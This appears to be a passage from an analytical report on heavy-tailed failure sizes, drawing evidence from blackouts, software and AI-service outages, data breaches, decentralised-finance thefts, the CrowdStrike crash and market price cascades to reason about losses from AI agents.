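Differences in how much money agents control can also matter more than the errors themselves. If errors are limited in size but the sums that agents control follow a power law, and the two are unrelated, the losses have the same α as the sums. A limit on the money an agent can move would then cut off the tail without making the agent more accurate. To measure how errors relate to losses, a company would have to record each error in its agents' logs and what it eventually cost, including the errors that cost nothing.

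## Evidence from power grids

Power grids are the best-studied case of large failures in a system that people build and run. For decades, North American power companies have had to report blackouts above a fixed size, in units that can be added together, such as megawatts or customers. Engineers also understand the physics well enough to simulate a grid, change one thing about it and count the blackouts that follow. Research has produced two competing explanations of why blackout sizes are heavy-tailed, and they favour different fixes.

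### Twenty-two years of blackouts

*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) analyses the reports from 1984 to 2006. (This Newman is David Newman, a physicist at the University of Alaska, not the author of the review of power laws.) Companies had to report, for example, an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts for more than 15 minutes, or a loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour. The record leaves out smaller and far more common local outages. Companies file these reports quickly, so the researchers used later accounts to correct the data for four of the largest Western blackouts.

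They fitted power laws with the method of Clauset and colleagues, treating the Eastern and Western grids separately and then pooling them with Texas.

| Measure of size | Grid | α | Blackouts in the tail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power lost | North America | 1.16 | 123 | 0.45 |
| Power lost | West | 0.98 | 102 | 0.68 |
| Power lost | East | 0.82 | 204 | 0.04 |
| Customers cut off | North America | 0.82 | 252 | 0.59 |
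| Customers cut off | West | 0.92 | 70 | 0.99 |
| Customers cut off | East | 0.84 | 153 | 0.37 |

The power law passes the test in five of the six series and fails for power lost in the East. Carreras and colleagues attribute the poor fit to a shortage of large blackouts, but that series has more tail events than the other two for power lost, and a small sample usually makes a power law harder to reject. They didn't compare the power law with a lognormal, and 70 to 252 tail events would be too few to tell the two apart reliably. Every earlier group that had studied these reports also found a heavy tail, so the evidence that the tail is heavy is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

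The share of damage that comes from large blackouts depends on α and on how quickly cost rises with size. Blackouts ten times larger are 10^α times rarer. If a blackout's cost is proportional to its size raised to the power γ, each of these larger blackouts also costs 10^γ times as much. The blackouts in each tenfold range of sizes therefore cost 10^(γ−α) times as much in total as those in the range below. Carreras and colleagues use a γ of 1.5, because larger blackouts also tend to last longer. With that γ and the Western α of 0.98, each range costs 3.3 times as much as the one below it. With a γ of 1, the ranges cost about the same.

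They also estimated costs directly from the Western data. Blackouts above 1,000 megawatts made up 26% of those above 100 megawatts but, by their estimate, caused over 90% of the cost if γ is 1.5 and roughly 70% if γ is 1. These estimates are rough, and a single event can change them. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the entire Western grid to the 22 years of data multiplies the estimated cost of large blackouts by almost five if γ is 1.5 and doubles it if γ is 1. No such blackout has happened. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026), a study of local grids, nevertheless extends the fitted line to the largest possible blackout, on the grounds that the record probably doesn't contain it yet.

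The blackouts started at random times, at a rate that changed slowly over the years, as one would expect if many unrelated events, such as storms and equipment faults, set them off. This timing doesn't rule out that the trigger affects a blackout's size, since a hurricane may well do more damage than a faulty switch. It also doesn't show whether a grid organises itself towards a critical state because, as Carreras and colleagues point out, the timing of triggers is a property of the events that hit the grid, not of the grid itself.

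If engineers respond to each large blackout by strengthening the grid, later blackouts should depend on earlier ones, so this dependence is a better clue to self-organisation. The Hurst exponent measures long-term dependence and is 0.5 when there is none. For power lost, it was 0.60 in the East and 0.46 in the West, so the evidence for long-term dependence is mild in the eastern grid and inconclusive in the western one.

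### How a grid could stay near its limit

Real grids are poor places to test safety measures against large blackouts. Carreras and colleagues calculate that even a ten-year average of Western blackout sizes would fall within a third of the true mean only slightly more than half the time. They and others have therefore relied on a simulation called OPA, after the initials of the institutions that developed it. It works in repeated days:

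1. Demand for electricity grows slightly, with random ups and downs.
2. A few lines fail at random. The program works out how power will flow through the remaining lines, and cuts off customers it can no longer supply.
3. Any line that this pushes to its limit may fail too. The program recalculates the flows and repeats this step until no more lines fail.
4. After a blackout, engineers raise the capacity of the lines that failed or were overloaded. They also build power stations when reserves run low.

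Step 4 supplies the feedback that self-organised criticality needs. While the grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare, so engineers upgrade little and growing demand uses up that capacity. As it runs low, blackouts become frequent and prompt many upgrades. Growing demand and the response to failures therefore push the grid towards the critical point from opposite sides, without anyone having to aim for it.

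In a simulated grid of 382 nodes, an outage of 20 lines was over a million times more likely than if lines failed independently. A planner who multiplied the failure rates of single lines would therefore rule out outages that the grid can produce. This shows that failures spread, but it's weak evidence that the grid is critical, because cascades with a branching ratio well below 1 can also make large outages vastly more likely than independent failures would.

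This feedback also doesn't always produce a power law. According to *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, earlier researchers simulated a growing grid that engineers kept upgrading, and its blackout sizes followed an exponential distribution in the long run.

*Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (Po, Yeung and colleagues, 2018) did find a power law in a simpler model, a square network of 900 nodes. At each step one customer's demand rises, any overloaded line breaks, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload. Engineers then rebuild every broken line with a fixed percentage of spare capacity. The number of lines lost in a cascade followed a power law with α of about 0.54, whether the spare capacity was 1% or 320%. But the model raised each jump in demand by the same percentage as the spare capacity, so the two may have cancelled out. Its α is also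 well below the values for real blackouts, though the sizes of those blackouts were measured in megawatts or customers instead of lines.

### What happens when engineers prevent small blackouts

Newman, Carreras, Lynch and Dobson used OPA to test safety measures in *Exploring complex systems aspects of blackout risk and mitigation* (2011). In one experiment, they assumed that operators could relieve overloads on a few lines, so that no line failed unless many were overloaded at once. Small blackouts became rarer, but large ones became more frequent. Engineers in the model upgrade lines only after blackouts, so fewer small blackouts meant fewer upgrades while demand kept growing. When operators faced more overloads than they could relieve, the rest of the grid had little spare capacity to take the load.

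The 2011 paper compares this with putting out every small forest fire, which leaves more fuel for the fire that eventually escapes control. In the forest-fire model, rarer lightning similarly led to larger fires.

Other measures can make blackouts of all sizes rarer, but the ratio of large to small blackouts may stay about the same because the grid settles into a new balance that is still close to critical. Carreras and colleagues add that a measure against small blackouts sometimes raises the risk of large ones only after a delay. A trial lasting a year or two might therefore make such a measure look successful.

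The harmful effect depends on what prompts the upgrades. If engineers strengthened lines on a schedule, preventing a small blackout wouldn't cancel an upgrade. Po and colleagues tested this by adding maintenance before failures to their model. They tried three rules:

- When the average load across the network passes a threshold, engineers upgrade the most heavily loaded line, and repeat this until the average is back below the threshold.
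- Engineers upgrade every line whose own load passes a threshold.
- Engineers upgrade a fixed number of the most heavily loaded lines at every step.

All three rules reduced blackouts and moved the network away from the critical state. They also needed less new capacity in total than repairs alone, because repairs concentrate capacity on whichever lines broke, while maintenance spreads it more evenly. Under the first rule, total new capacity was lowest when engineers acted at an average load of about 20% of capacity. With a threshold above about 25%, the rule rarely took effect and the network returned to the critical state.

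The drawback is that the first two rules required many more jobs than repairs alone. The third needed fewer, but it worked well only if engineers upgraded at least three lines at every step, which took much more capacity. A real utility would also have to pay for land, permits and crews, which the model leaves out. Still, the result identifies a weakness in waiting for failures before deciding where to strengthen a system, because the upgrades end up in the wrong places.

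Real grids already follow a preventive rule called N−1, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any single line. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* applied this rule to several simulated grids, including a simplified model of the western United States, and started each run by removing two lines at random. Only about 3% of the runs overloaded any further line, but in the western model the few cascades that started could still be very large. The largest typically took out about 40% of all lines if overloaded lines failed together, and about 6% if they failed one at a time, with the current redistributing after each failure.

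Giving every line more spare capacity did change blackout sizes. Once lines could carry somewhat more than twice their normal current, the wide gap between small and very large blackouts disappeared and the distribution became roughly a power law. In these simulations, a power law was a sign of a well-protected grid, so finding one in real data does not prove that a design is dangerous.

### Cities as the source of the tail

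In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) offer an explanation that doesn't require a critical state. City sizes follow a power law. When failures split a grid into islands, the island with the largest city usually has too little power, and the shortage is roughly proportional to that city's size. Blackout sizes therefore follow a power law with the same exponent as city sizes.

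Their model makes this precise for a grid with one very large city and n nodes in total. Operators share generation among the nodes as evenly as the lines allow, so each of the other nodes supplies a fraction λ/n of the city's demand, y. The loading factor λ, between 0 and 1, measures how close to their limits the operators run the lines. If the cascade leaves k nodes cut off from the city, the blackout has a size of

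S = λ · (k/n) · y.

In a network of ten nodes with a λ of 0.9, a city of a million people receives enough power for 90,000 people from each of the other nodes. If four of those nodes lose their connection to the city, 360,000 people lose power. In a city ten times as large, the same failures would cut off 3.6 million. The variation in city sizes therefore determines α, while the lines affect only what fraction of the city loses power.

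Nesti and colleagues estimated an α of 1.31 for the number of customers cut off in US blackouts from 2002 to 2018, based on 448 tail events. They estimated 1.37 for US cities. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.08, so the two agree well.

The agreement is less impressive beside the earlier data, where Carreras and colleagues found exponents of 0.82 to 0.92 for customer numbers. Part of the difference may come from the cutoff. They list two other analyses of North American customer numbers, with α of 1.3 for blackouts above 230,000 customers and 1.14 above 291,000, while their own 0.82 uses a cutoff of 90,000. A lognormal or a truncated power law would produce an exponent that rises with the cutoff, but the analyses also differ in the periods they cover and how they treat the data. Exponents also varied widely among the five US utilities that Ahmad and Dobson studied, so a match between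 two national figures is modest support for a mechanism.

Nesti and colleagues simulated the German transmission grid hour by hour for a year, removing one random line each time. At a λ of 0.7, nearly 98% of the blackouts involved a single disconnection. At 0.9, 90% did, and fewer than 4% involved four or more. Most of the customers lost power in one or a few large steps, unlike in a branching process, where many small failures add up.

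However, the simulated German blackouts didn't have a power-law tail. The German network has fixed cities and fewer than 600 nodes, and Nesti and colleagues say a network might need about 10,000 to reproduce the tail. Their large artificial networks reproduced it when city sizes followed a power law, but not when city sizes were spread evenly over a range. City sizes can therefore produce the tail, but whether they do so in a real grid remains open.

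Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks*, extend the argument to traffic jams and other failures in networks where overloads spread. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a very large failure most likely happens because one node is much larger than the rest. They get the tail exponent of costs by dividing that of node sizes, α, by b, as in the α/b rule for errors and harm in AI agents. With the α of 1.37 for cities and the b of 1.5 that Carreras and colleagues use for costs, the result is about 0.91. Because this is below 1, the mean cost may have no limit except the size of the grid, even if the mean number of customers affected is finite.

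### What the dispute means for the choice of fix

In the city-size model, the probability that a blackout exceeds size x is close to Cx^(−α) for large x. Upgrades to the network change C but not α. Nesti and colleagues expect upgrades to reduce large blackouts only modestly. By their formula, lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.7 would make large blackouts about 29% rarer if the same lines still failed. They therefore suggest investing in local generation and storage that can keep customers supplied through a blackout of a given length.

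Their argument for this is about costs. The lengths of blackouts have a much thinner tail than the number of customers affected, so a battery that lasts for a particular number of hours would cover most blackouts. Many factories also lose a lot in the first minutes of a blackout and less per minute after that. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that costs grow as size to the power γ = 1.5, which treats every hour without power as equally costly. If most of the damage comes at the start, a γ nearer 1 is more realistic, and large blackouts account for less of the total cost.

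But an unchanged α is a weak reason to reject upgrades. If an upgrade halves C, large blackouts of every size become half as frequent, and the expected loss from them also halves. Whether the upgrade is worth buying depends on its price. Janicka and colleagues, including two of the city-size paper's three authors, are more favourable to upgrades and write that a lower constant can bring "meaningful improvements in large networks". They also suggest ranking parts of a network by how likely they are to trigger a large cascade, and watching the highest-ranked parts most closely.

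The models disagree more sharply about trigger-level fixes. In the city-size model, a company that halves the number of initial line failures also halves the number of large blackouts. In OPA, having fewer initial failures may slow upgrades until the grid runs closer to its limit, so large blackouts may fall by less than half or even increase. If people strengthen the grid even when nothing has gone wrong, preventing triggers is much safer than it is in OPA.

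Local storage is attractive under either explanation, although it protects only those who have it. A hospital battery protects patients whether the blackout came from a long cascade or a single split. It also doesn't interfere with the feedback in OPA, because lines still fail and engineers still upgrade them.

Both patterns have a plausible counterpart in AI. A model provider with millions of customers resembles a large city, and a company that restricts its AI agents only after an incident resembles the engineers in the OPA model. The grid research doesn't show which resemblance is closer.

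### The Iberian blackout and the future European grid

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in what *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) calls the most severe European blackout in more than two decades. Neither OPA nor the city-size model could have reproduced it, because both simulate only failures that spread through overloaded lines, and this one spread through rising voltage.

Half an hour before the blackout, the flow of power across the European grid began to swing back and forth. Spanish operators responded by cutting exports to France and connecting 11 more transmission lines. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that the extra lines damped the swings but worsened the high voltage in Spain, which was a root cause of the blackout. Generators then disconnected to prevent damage, which let the voltage rise further and caused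 more of them to disconnect. Any change to a network's structure can, like these extra connections, make one kind of failure less likely and another more likely.

The final report of an expert panel, published by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), blamed the 2025 Iberian blackout on many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control and uneven means of stabilising the grid. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) repeated a phrase common in press coverage of large blackouts. Carreras and colleagues had complained ten years earlier that the press uses it even when a heavy tail means that people should expect a large blackout occasionally. But that expectation doesn't identify the cause of a particular blackout, and the details of this one pointed to specific repairs.

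*Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026) reports the power engineer Bialek's finding that some generators disconnected unnecessarily because their high-voltage protection was set too low. Raising those settings is a structural fix in this report's sense, because it makes each failure less likely to cause another, whatever started the first. It is also cheap and needs no new power lines. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) adds that the technology for the ENTSO-E panel's recommendations already exists.

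The panel also wanted countries to recover faster from blackouts. Digital Substation reports that the panel called for compulsory tests, at least every three years, of the power stations that must restart without outside electricity. In *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, González (2026) reports the regulator's warning that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process in Spain. These tests could shorten a blackout, but they wouldn't prevent one or reduce the number of people it reaches.

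The mix of fixes may need to change as wind and solar power replace coal and gas. Wind farms cluster around the North Sea and solar farms in the south, so electricity must travel farther. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) explains that heavier flows between regions make overloads more likely and leave a larger imbalance if the grid splits into islands. Such a grid also has less inertia, the stored motion of heavy spinning generators that slows sudden changes, so each island is harder to stabilise.

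In a December 2026 paper in *Joule*, Titz, Witthaut and colleagues simulated this change with billions of possible triggers. In Touch with Science's *How a cleaner power grid could keep the lights on* (2026) reports that more lines along existing routes or fast-acting batteries could make widespread blackouts less likely, and that the two upgrades could return the risk of the largest outages to its modelled 2022 level. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) reports that this would cost €1.1 billion to €2.5 billion a year, adding about 2% to what Europe now spends on its electricity system.

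The argument over α leaves out this kind of estimate, which gives a price for a particular reduction in large failures. The estimate is consistent with the city-size model, in which upgrades can make large blackouts rarer without changing α. But it covers only some of the ways a grid can fail. Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer at the University of León, told SMC España that the simplified calculation of power flows can't represent voltage instability, the problem behind the Iberian blackout.

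## Evidence from software outages and cyber losses

Most deployed AI is software that runs in data centres, so records of ordinary software failures are the closest thing to a long record of AI failures. These records measure the size of an outage by its duration, the number of users affected or its financial cost. A heavy tail in one measure doesn't imply a heavy tail in the others, because a short outage can cost more than a long one.

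### How long outages last

Software companies often judge their incident response by the mean time to resolve an incident. Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, tested this metric in simulations that used real incidents from several internet companies. He drew two random groups of incidents, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the averages. The shortened group often had the higher average, so a company that had become faster at repairs could conclude that it had become slower.

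Language-model services have the same problem. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected the status-page data that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published up to August 2024. The last column of the table is calculated from their availability figures.

| Service | Hours to resolve, median / mean | Days between failures, median / mean | Worst day's share of all downtime |
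|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 1.23 / 2.56 | 1.99 / 5.64 | 8% |
| ChatGPT | 1.32 / 3.64 | 2.04 / 4.01 | 12% |
| DALL·E | 1.02 / 3.03 | 4.63 / 18.24 | 21% |
| OpenAI Playground | 1.09 / 2.95 | 16.80 / 39.93 | 25% |
| Anthropic API | 0.77 / 2.81 | 2.09 / 5.22 | 42% |
| Claude | 0.93 / 3.16 | 1.74 / 4.79 | 26% |
| Anthropic Console | 0.93 / 2.05 | 1.90 / 5.73 | 38% |
| Character.AI | 1.00 / 3.95 | 3.94 / 8.74 | 11% |

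In an exponential distribution, the mean is 1.44 times the median. In these data, the mean is 2.1 to 4.0 times the median for repair times and 2.0 to 3.9 times for the gaps between failures, so both are more uneven than an exponential distribution. The uneven gaps mean that failures come in bursts. These bursts could arise because OpenAI's and Anthropic's services fail more on weekdays and their failure rates changed as they grew, so they don't show that one failure causes the next.

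If repair times are lognormal, ChatGPT's median and mean imply a spread, s, of about 1.4. Estimating the mean with a standard error of 10% would then take about 660 incidents. ChatGPT had 157 in about a year and a half, so collecting that many would take more than six years at that rate. Estimating the median equally precisely would take only about half as many incidents, but the median doesn't show how long the longest ones last.

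Chu and colleagues didn't fit a distribution, and their figures on the longest incidents are hard to interpret. Only 1.6% of OpenAI's incidents took between 10 and 24 hours, but 6% took more than a day. A smoothly falling tail would normally have more incidents in the 10-to-24-hour range. Staff may have left some incidents open while they watched a fix, since checking took up 44% to 83% of the recorded time, depending on the service. The averages also look too low. Anthropic's reported mean is 2.7 hours, but the mean would be at least 2.5 hours even if every incident lasted the shortest time in its duration range.

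Downtime is a better measure of what users experienced. ChatGPT's incidents stayed open for about 570 hours in total, but the service was fully or partly down for only 86. Providers often reduce this further by counting a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute:

scaled downtime = major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes.

By this measure, the worst day caused 42% of the Anthropic API's downtime over 14 months. If the lengths of 25 outages followed an exponential distribution, the longest would typically cause about 15% of the total. The worst day's share is above the exponential figure for seven of the eight services, all except Character.AI. These aren't eight independent results, because services from the same company often fail together. Downtime is also capped at 24 hours per day.

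Later studies haven't settled the shape of the tail. *FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automatically collects and analyses incident reports, which should make it easier to fit a distribution properly. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 severe incidents in language-model serving by cause, such as faults in the infrastructure or in the software that runs the model.

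Status pages also miss failures in which the service keeps running but gives wrong answers. In the 150 incidents that *Compound AI System Reliability* examined, engineers took 12 minutes on average to detect a crash and 4.2 days to detect a silent failure. In one case, a company rebuilt its search index and its AI's answers fell from 0.82 to 0.59 on a standard accuracy score. Nobody noticed for 11 days because every automatic health check passed, so an analyst who used only outage records would count this failure as zero hours.

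### How many users they hit

There is even less public data on how many people an AI outage affects. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes an analysis of 3.7 million problems that American users reported to the website Downdetector between January 2025 and April 2026. Across four AI apps, the number of days on which an app had more than ten times its median number of reports rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. If the median covers the whole period, user growth would produce some of this rise, because the same fault would generate more reports in 2026 than in 2025.

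The number of services that fail together is a rough substitute. Chu and colleagues found that 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services, while only 8% of OpenAI's affected all four. They suggest that OpenAI isolates its services better. But the incident reports seldom explain the cause, so it is unclear whether the services failed together because they share hardware or because a fault in one overloaded another.

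They saw no correlation between different companies' outages, and suggest that users keep one company's service as a backup for another's. The evidence that the outages are uncorrelated is weak. ChatGPT had an outage on seven of the 29 days when Claude had one, compared with the three we would expect from its overall rate of about 11% of days. Both services tend to fail on weekdays, which explains part of the difference, but seven days are too few to conclude much about the rest. Notebookcheck (2026) warns that two subscriptions protect a user only if they don't depend on the same infrastructure.

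### The dispute over data breaches

Data breaches have a longer record and a natural unit, the number of personal records exposed. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 breaches from 2000 to 2008. Above about 70,000 records, they found a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1, which implies an infinite mean. A stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential, fit no better above that size, but they didn't test a lognormal.

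*Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) fitted more than 20 distributions to 2,253 American data breaches of all sizes from 2005 to 2015. Only the lognormal passed the goodness-of-fit test, with a p-value of 0.21. The test was probably too lenient, because it compared the data with a curve fitted to the same data, without the refitting to simulated samples that Clauset and colleagues use. The lognormal also fit poorly for breaches of more than a million records, which matter most here.

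The two results conflict less than they seem to. Maillart and Sornette fitted a power law only to the tail, while Edwards and colleagues fitted a lognormal to the whole range, which a pure power law was unlikely to match. Edwards and colleagues say the earlier power law is indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal.

Using later data, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) found in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* that the tail had become heavier only for attacks by outside hackers. For these attacks, α fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. A lognormal and a power law with an upper limit fit the recent attacks about equally well, and a pure power law fit significantly worse. Some limit has to exist, because nobody can steal more records than an organisation holds.

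Unequal exposure explains much of this tail. In the data of Wheatley and colleagues, large web companies had about 4% of the breaches above 10,000 records but 70% of the records. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest losses grow with an organisation's number of employees to the power 1.3. Organisation sizes follow a power law with α near 1, so the α/b rule gives an exponent of 1/1.3, or 0.77, for breaches, close to the 0.7 that Maillart and Sornette measured. Edwards and colleagues found no significant correlation between a university's enrolment and the size of its breaches. Both findings can be true if an organisation's size limits its worst breach but has little effect on a typical one.

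Large breaches may not cause most of the cost, even if the number of records exposed is heavy-tailed. Wheatley and colleagues cite two estimates of how cost grows with the number of records. In the first, which covers breaches of up to 100,000 records, cost grows as the number of records to the power 0.76. The second includes larger breaches and gives a power of 0.3. With α at 0.35 for records, the tail exponent for cost is 0.46 under the first estimate and 1.17 under the second, so the mean cost is infinite under the first and finite under the second.

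They also estimate that American breaches of up to 100,000 records cost about $42 billion a year, and larger ones about $10 billion. Large breaches would then account for about a fifth of the cost, even though they expose most of the records. The estimate is rough. They assume that 28% of firms with more than 100 employees suffer a moderate breach each year, averaging 10,000 records at $150 each, and that records in large breaches cost $5 each. If these assumptions are about right, preventing smaller breaches would save more money than preventing large ones.

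Data on financial losses don't settle the shape of the tail either. *Keep It Real* (2017) fitted several distributions to operational losses (from causes such as fraud and failed systems) and found that a power law and a lognormal described the tail about equally well.

### Losses in decentralised finance

Decentralised finance consists of lending and trading services that run as programs on a blockchain. Their losses are easier to measure because thefts leave a public record of how much money was taken. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) analysed 601 technical attacks from 2016 to 2026 that together cost $9.6 billion. Fewer than 50 attacks caused about 80% of the losses.

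They report that the losses follow a power law with α of about 1.33, but their own test counts against it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.150, a gap of 15 percentage points between the data and the fitted law. They treat the p-value of below 0.001 as confirmation, but in the usual form of this test such a small value rejects the power law. They don't compare the power law with a lognormal or any other distribution.

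They don't say whether 1.33 is the tail exponent or the density exponent, and neither reading fits well over the whole range. If it is the tail exponent, the largest 50 of the 601 attacks would cause about 54% of the losses, well short of the reported 80%. If it is the density exponent, the tail exponent is 0.33, and the largest attack alone would typically cause more than half of the losses. The $625 million theft from the Ronin network, one of the largest they mention, accounts for less than 7% of the total. The power law might hold only above some cutoff, but they don't give one. The 80% figure is a simple count, so it doesn't depend on the fit.

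The choice of incidents matters even more than the exponent. Elem and Talmon left out ten collapses, including those of the currency Terra and the exchange FTX, because no emergency pause could have prevented them. These ten cost $61.8 billion, over six times as much as the 601 attacks combined, and account for 78% of the losses in the full list of 705 incidents. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of emergency pauses, but the resulting tail describes only failures that one kind of fix might address.

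In one attack in the study, the size of the loss depended on whether the team could pause trading. In November 2025 attackers exploited the trading service Balancer and drained its older pools of money, where the pause function had expired. In newer pools, where the function still worked, the team paused trading after an alert and contained the loss. Speed also mattered in the wider sample of 52 interventions. A few people holding the keys typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes and a committee in 60 to 90, while a vote of all members took days or weeks. Some attacks finish within a single transaction, too quickly for any human to pause them.

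### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. According to the company's later analysis, the file made Falcon try to read a 21st piece of information when the program had supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then.

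An ordinary programming mistake triggered the outage. Falcon had contained the mismatch for months, but no earlier file had made it read the 21st item. CrowdStrike's checking program missed the problem because it also had a bug.

The size of this failure looks very different on each of the three measures. The faulty file was available for little more than an hour, but many machines crashed each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand over several days. The 8.5 million affected computers were fewer than 1% of those running Windows, yet the insurance analytics company Parametrix estimated that the crash cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Big companies had installed Falcon on machines that ran airports, banks and hospitals, so the cost depended on which computers failed as well as how many.

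The file's reach explains how many computers crashed. No crashed computer made another one crash, so the branching ratio between computers was zero. A computer crashed if it ran the affected version of Falcon on Windows and received the file. This is unequal exposure, like that of a large web company whose single database holds billions of records.

However, spreading explains part of the cost. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main American competitors recovered sooner. Its system for matching crews to flights couldn't keep up with the number of changes, so the disruption continued after many of the computers were working again. Delta put its loss at about $500 million. If that figure and Parametrix's are both right, Delta bore about 9% of the loss among the 500 largest companies. Faster manual scheduling would have been an absorbing measure because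 it would have reduced Delta's loss without preventing any of the crashes.

The changes afterwards included all three kinds of fix. CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and improved its tests, which makes similar mistakes rarer. It also began sending such files to a small group of machines first and let customers delay them, which limits how many machines a bad file can reach. Microsoft required security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, and began work on letting their products run outside the core of Windows, where a fault is less likely to crash the whole machine. Microsoft also built a way to repair computers remotely when they can't start. None of these changes reduces the number of companies that depend on the same product.

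The provider of a hosted AI model could withdraw a faulty update from its own servers, so a crash would probably end sooner than one that required repairing customers' machines by hand. But an update that made the model give plausible wrong answers might go unnoticed for days, and customers would then have to find and correct every decision based on those answers.

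## Evidence from financial crashes

Exchanges record prices to a fraction of a second, so researchers have far more data on market falls than on blackouts or software outages. Programs also make a growing share of trading decisions. Market data is therefore a long record of automated systems reacting to one another, although most of it measures price changes rather than harm.

### How heavy the tail of returns is

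A return is the percentage change in a price over a fixed period, such as a day. Large returns follow a power law with α near 3. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) shows this for 28,415 daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1896 to 2000. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (Bouchaud, 2024) puts α between 3 and 5 for almost everything that people trade.

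This tail is much lighter than that of blackouts. At α = 3, a fall ten times as large is 1,000 times rarer. For power lost in blackouts on the western American grid, α is about 1, so a blackout ten times as large is only ten times rarer. Returns have a finite mean and variance because α is above 2, but the variance is still hard to estimate. Squared returns have a tail exponent of 1.5, so halving the error in the estimate takes eight times as much data.

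Returns look milder partly because of how people measure them. A blackout record covers an event until power is restored, but a daily return covers only one day of trading, so a three-day crash counts as three events. Returns can also understate harm, because a fund that has borrowed 95% of the money it invests loses all its own money in a 5% fall.

In 2003 the economist Xavier Gabaix and colleagues proposed that the tail in returns comes from large investors. Trading volume has an α of about 1.5, and they argued that price changes scale with the square root of volume. By the α/b rule, returns would then have an α of 1.5/0.5 = 3. This explanation relies on unequal sizes, like the one that traces blackouts to large cities.

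In *On the origin of power law tails in price fluctuations*, Farmer and Lillo objected that buy orders tend to follow other buy orders over long periods, which invalidates the statistics behind the square-root relation between order size and price change. Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues replied in *On the Origin of Power-Law Fluctuations in Stock Prices* with data on 1,000 American stocks, and found the same relation after allowing for investors who split large orders. Bouchaud still disagrees, arguing that large funds split their orders into pieces too small to move the price much, and that big jumps happen when the people willing to trade suddenly withdraw. He also cites several studies in which most big jumps did not coincide with news. If he is right, the heavy tail comes from how traders react to each other.

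### How many price changes cause others

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, tried to measure that reaction. They used the E-mini, a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, and counted each change in the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. Their model, a Hawkes process, assumes that every price change briefly raises the chance of another. The expected rate of changes at time t is

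λ(t) = μ + σβ Σ e^(−β(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all earlier changes, at times tᵢ. Here μ is the rate of changes that come from outside, such as news, β is how fast the influence of a change fades, and σ is the branching ratio. Since the average cascade has 1/(1 − σ) changes and only the first comes from outside, σ is also the share of changes that earlier ones caused.

They fitted the model to 24 million price changes between 1998 and 2010, in windows of 10 to 30 minutes. Their estimate of σ was about 0.3 until 2000, reached 0.6 in 2002 and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They linked the rise to the growth of automated trading. If the rise is real, the average cascade grew from 1.4 price changes to between 3 and 5.

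Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, argued that the rise in σ reported by Filimonov and Sornette wasn't real. They let the influence of a price change fade slowly, as a power law, and fitted two months of data at a time. Their σ stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. To explain why the earlier estimates differed, they simulated markets in which σ was always exactly 1 but traders reacted faster each year, then applied Filimonov and Sornette's method. The estimates came out below 1 and rose steadily, much as in the original study. This happened because the method used 30-minute windows, which miss any slower reactions, and they miss fewer as trading speeds up.

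A follow-up, *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014), estimated σ without assuming how influence fades. It compares the variance of the number of price changes per window with the mean:

σ ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance).

If windows contain 100 changes on average, with a variance of 2,500, σ is about 0.8. The estimate stayed constant when the window halved in length every 18 months to keep pace with faster trading.

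But long windows cause the opposite error. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, simulated price changes that alternated between calm and busy periods but never caused one another, so the true σ was 0. The fitted σ was close to 1, because the model assumed that outside events triggered price changes at a constant rate, so the busy periods could only be fitted as chain reactions.

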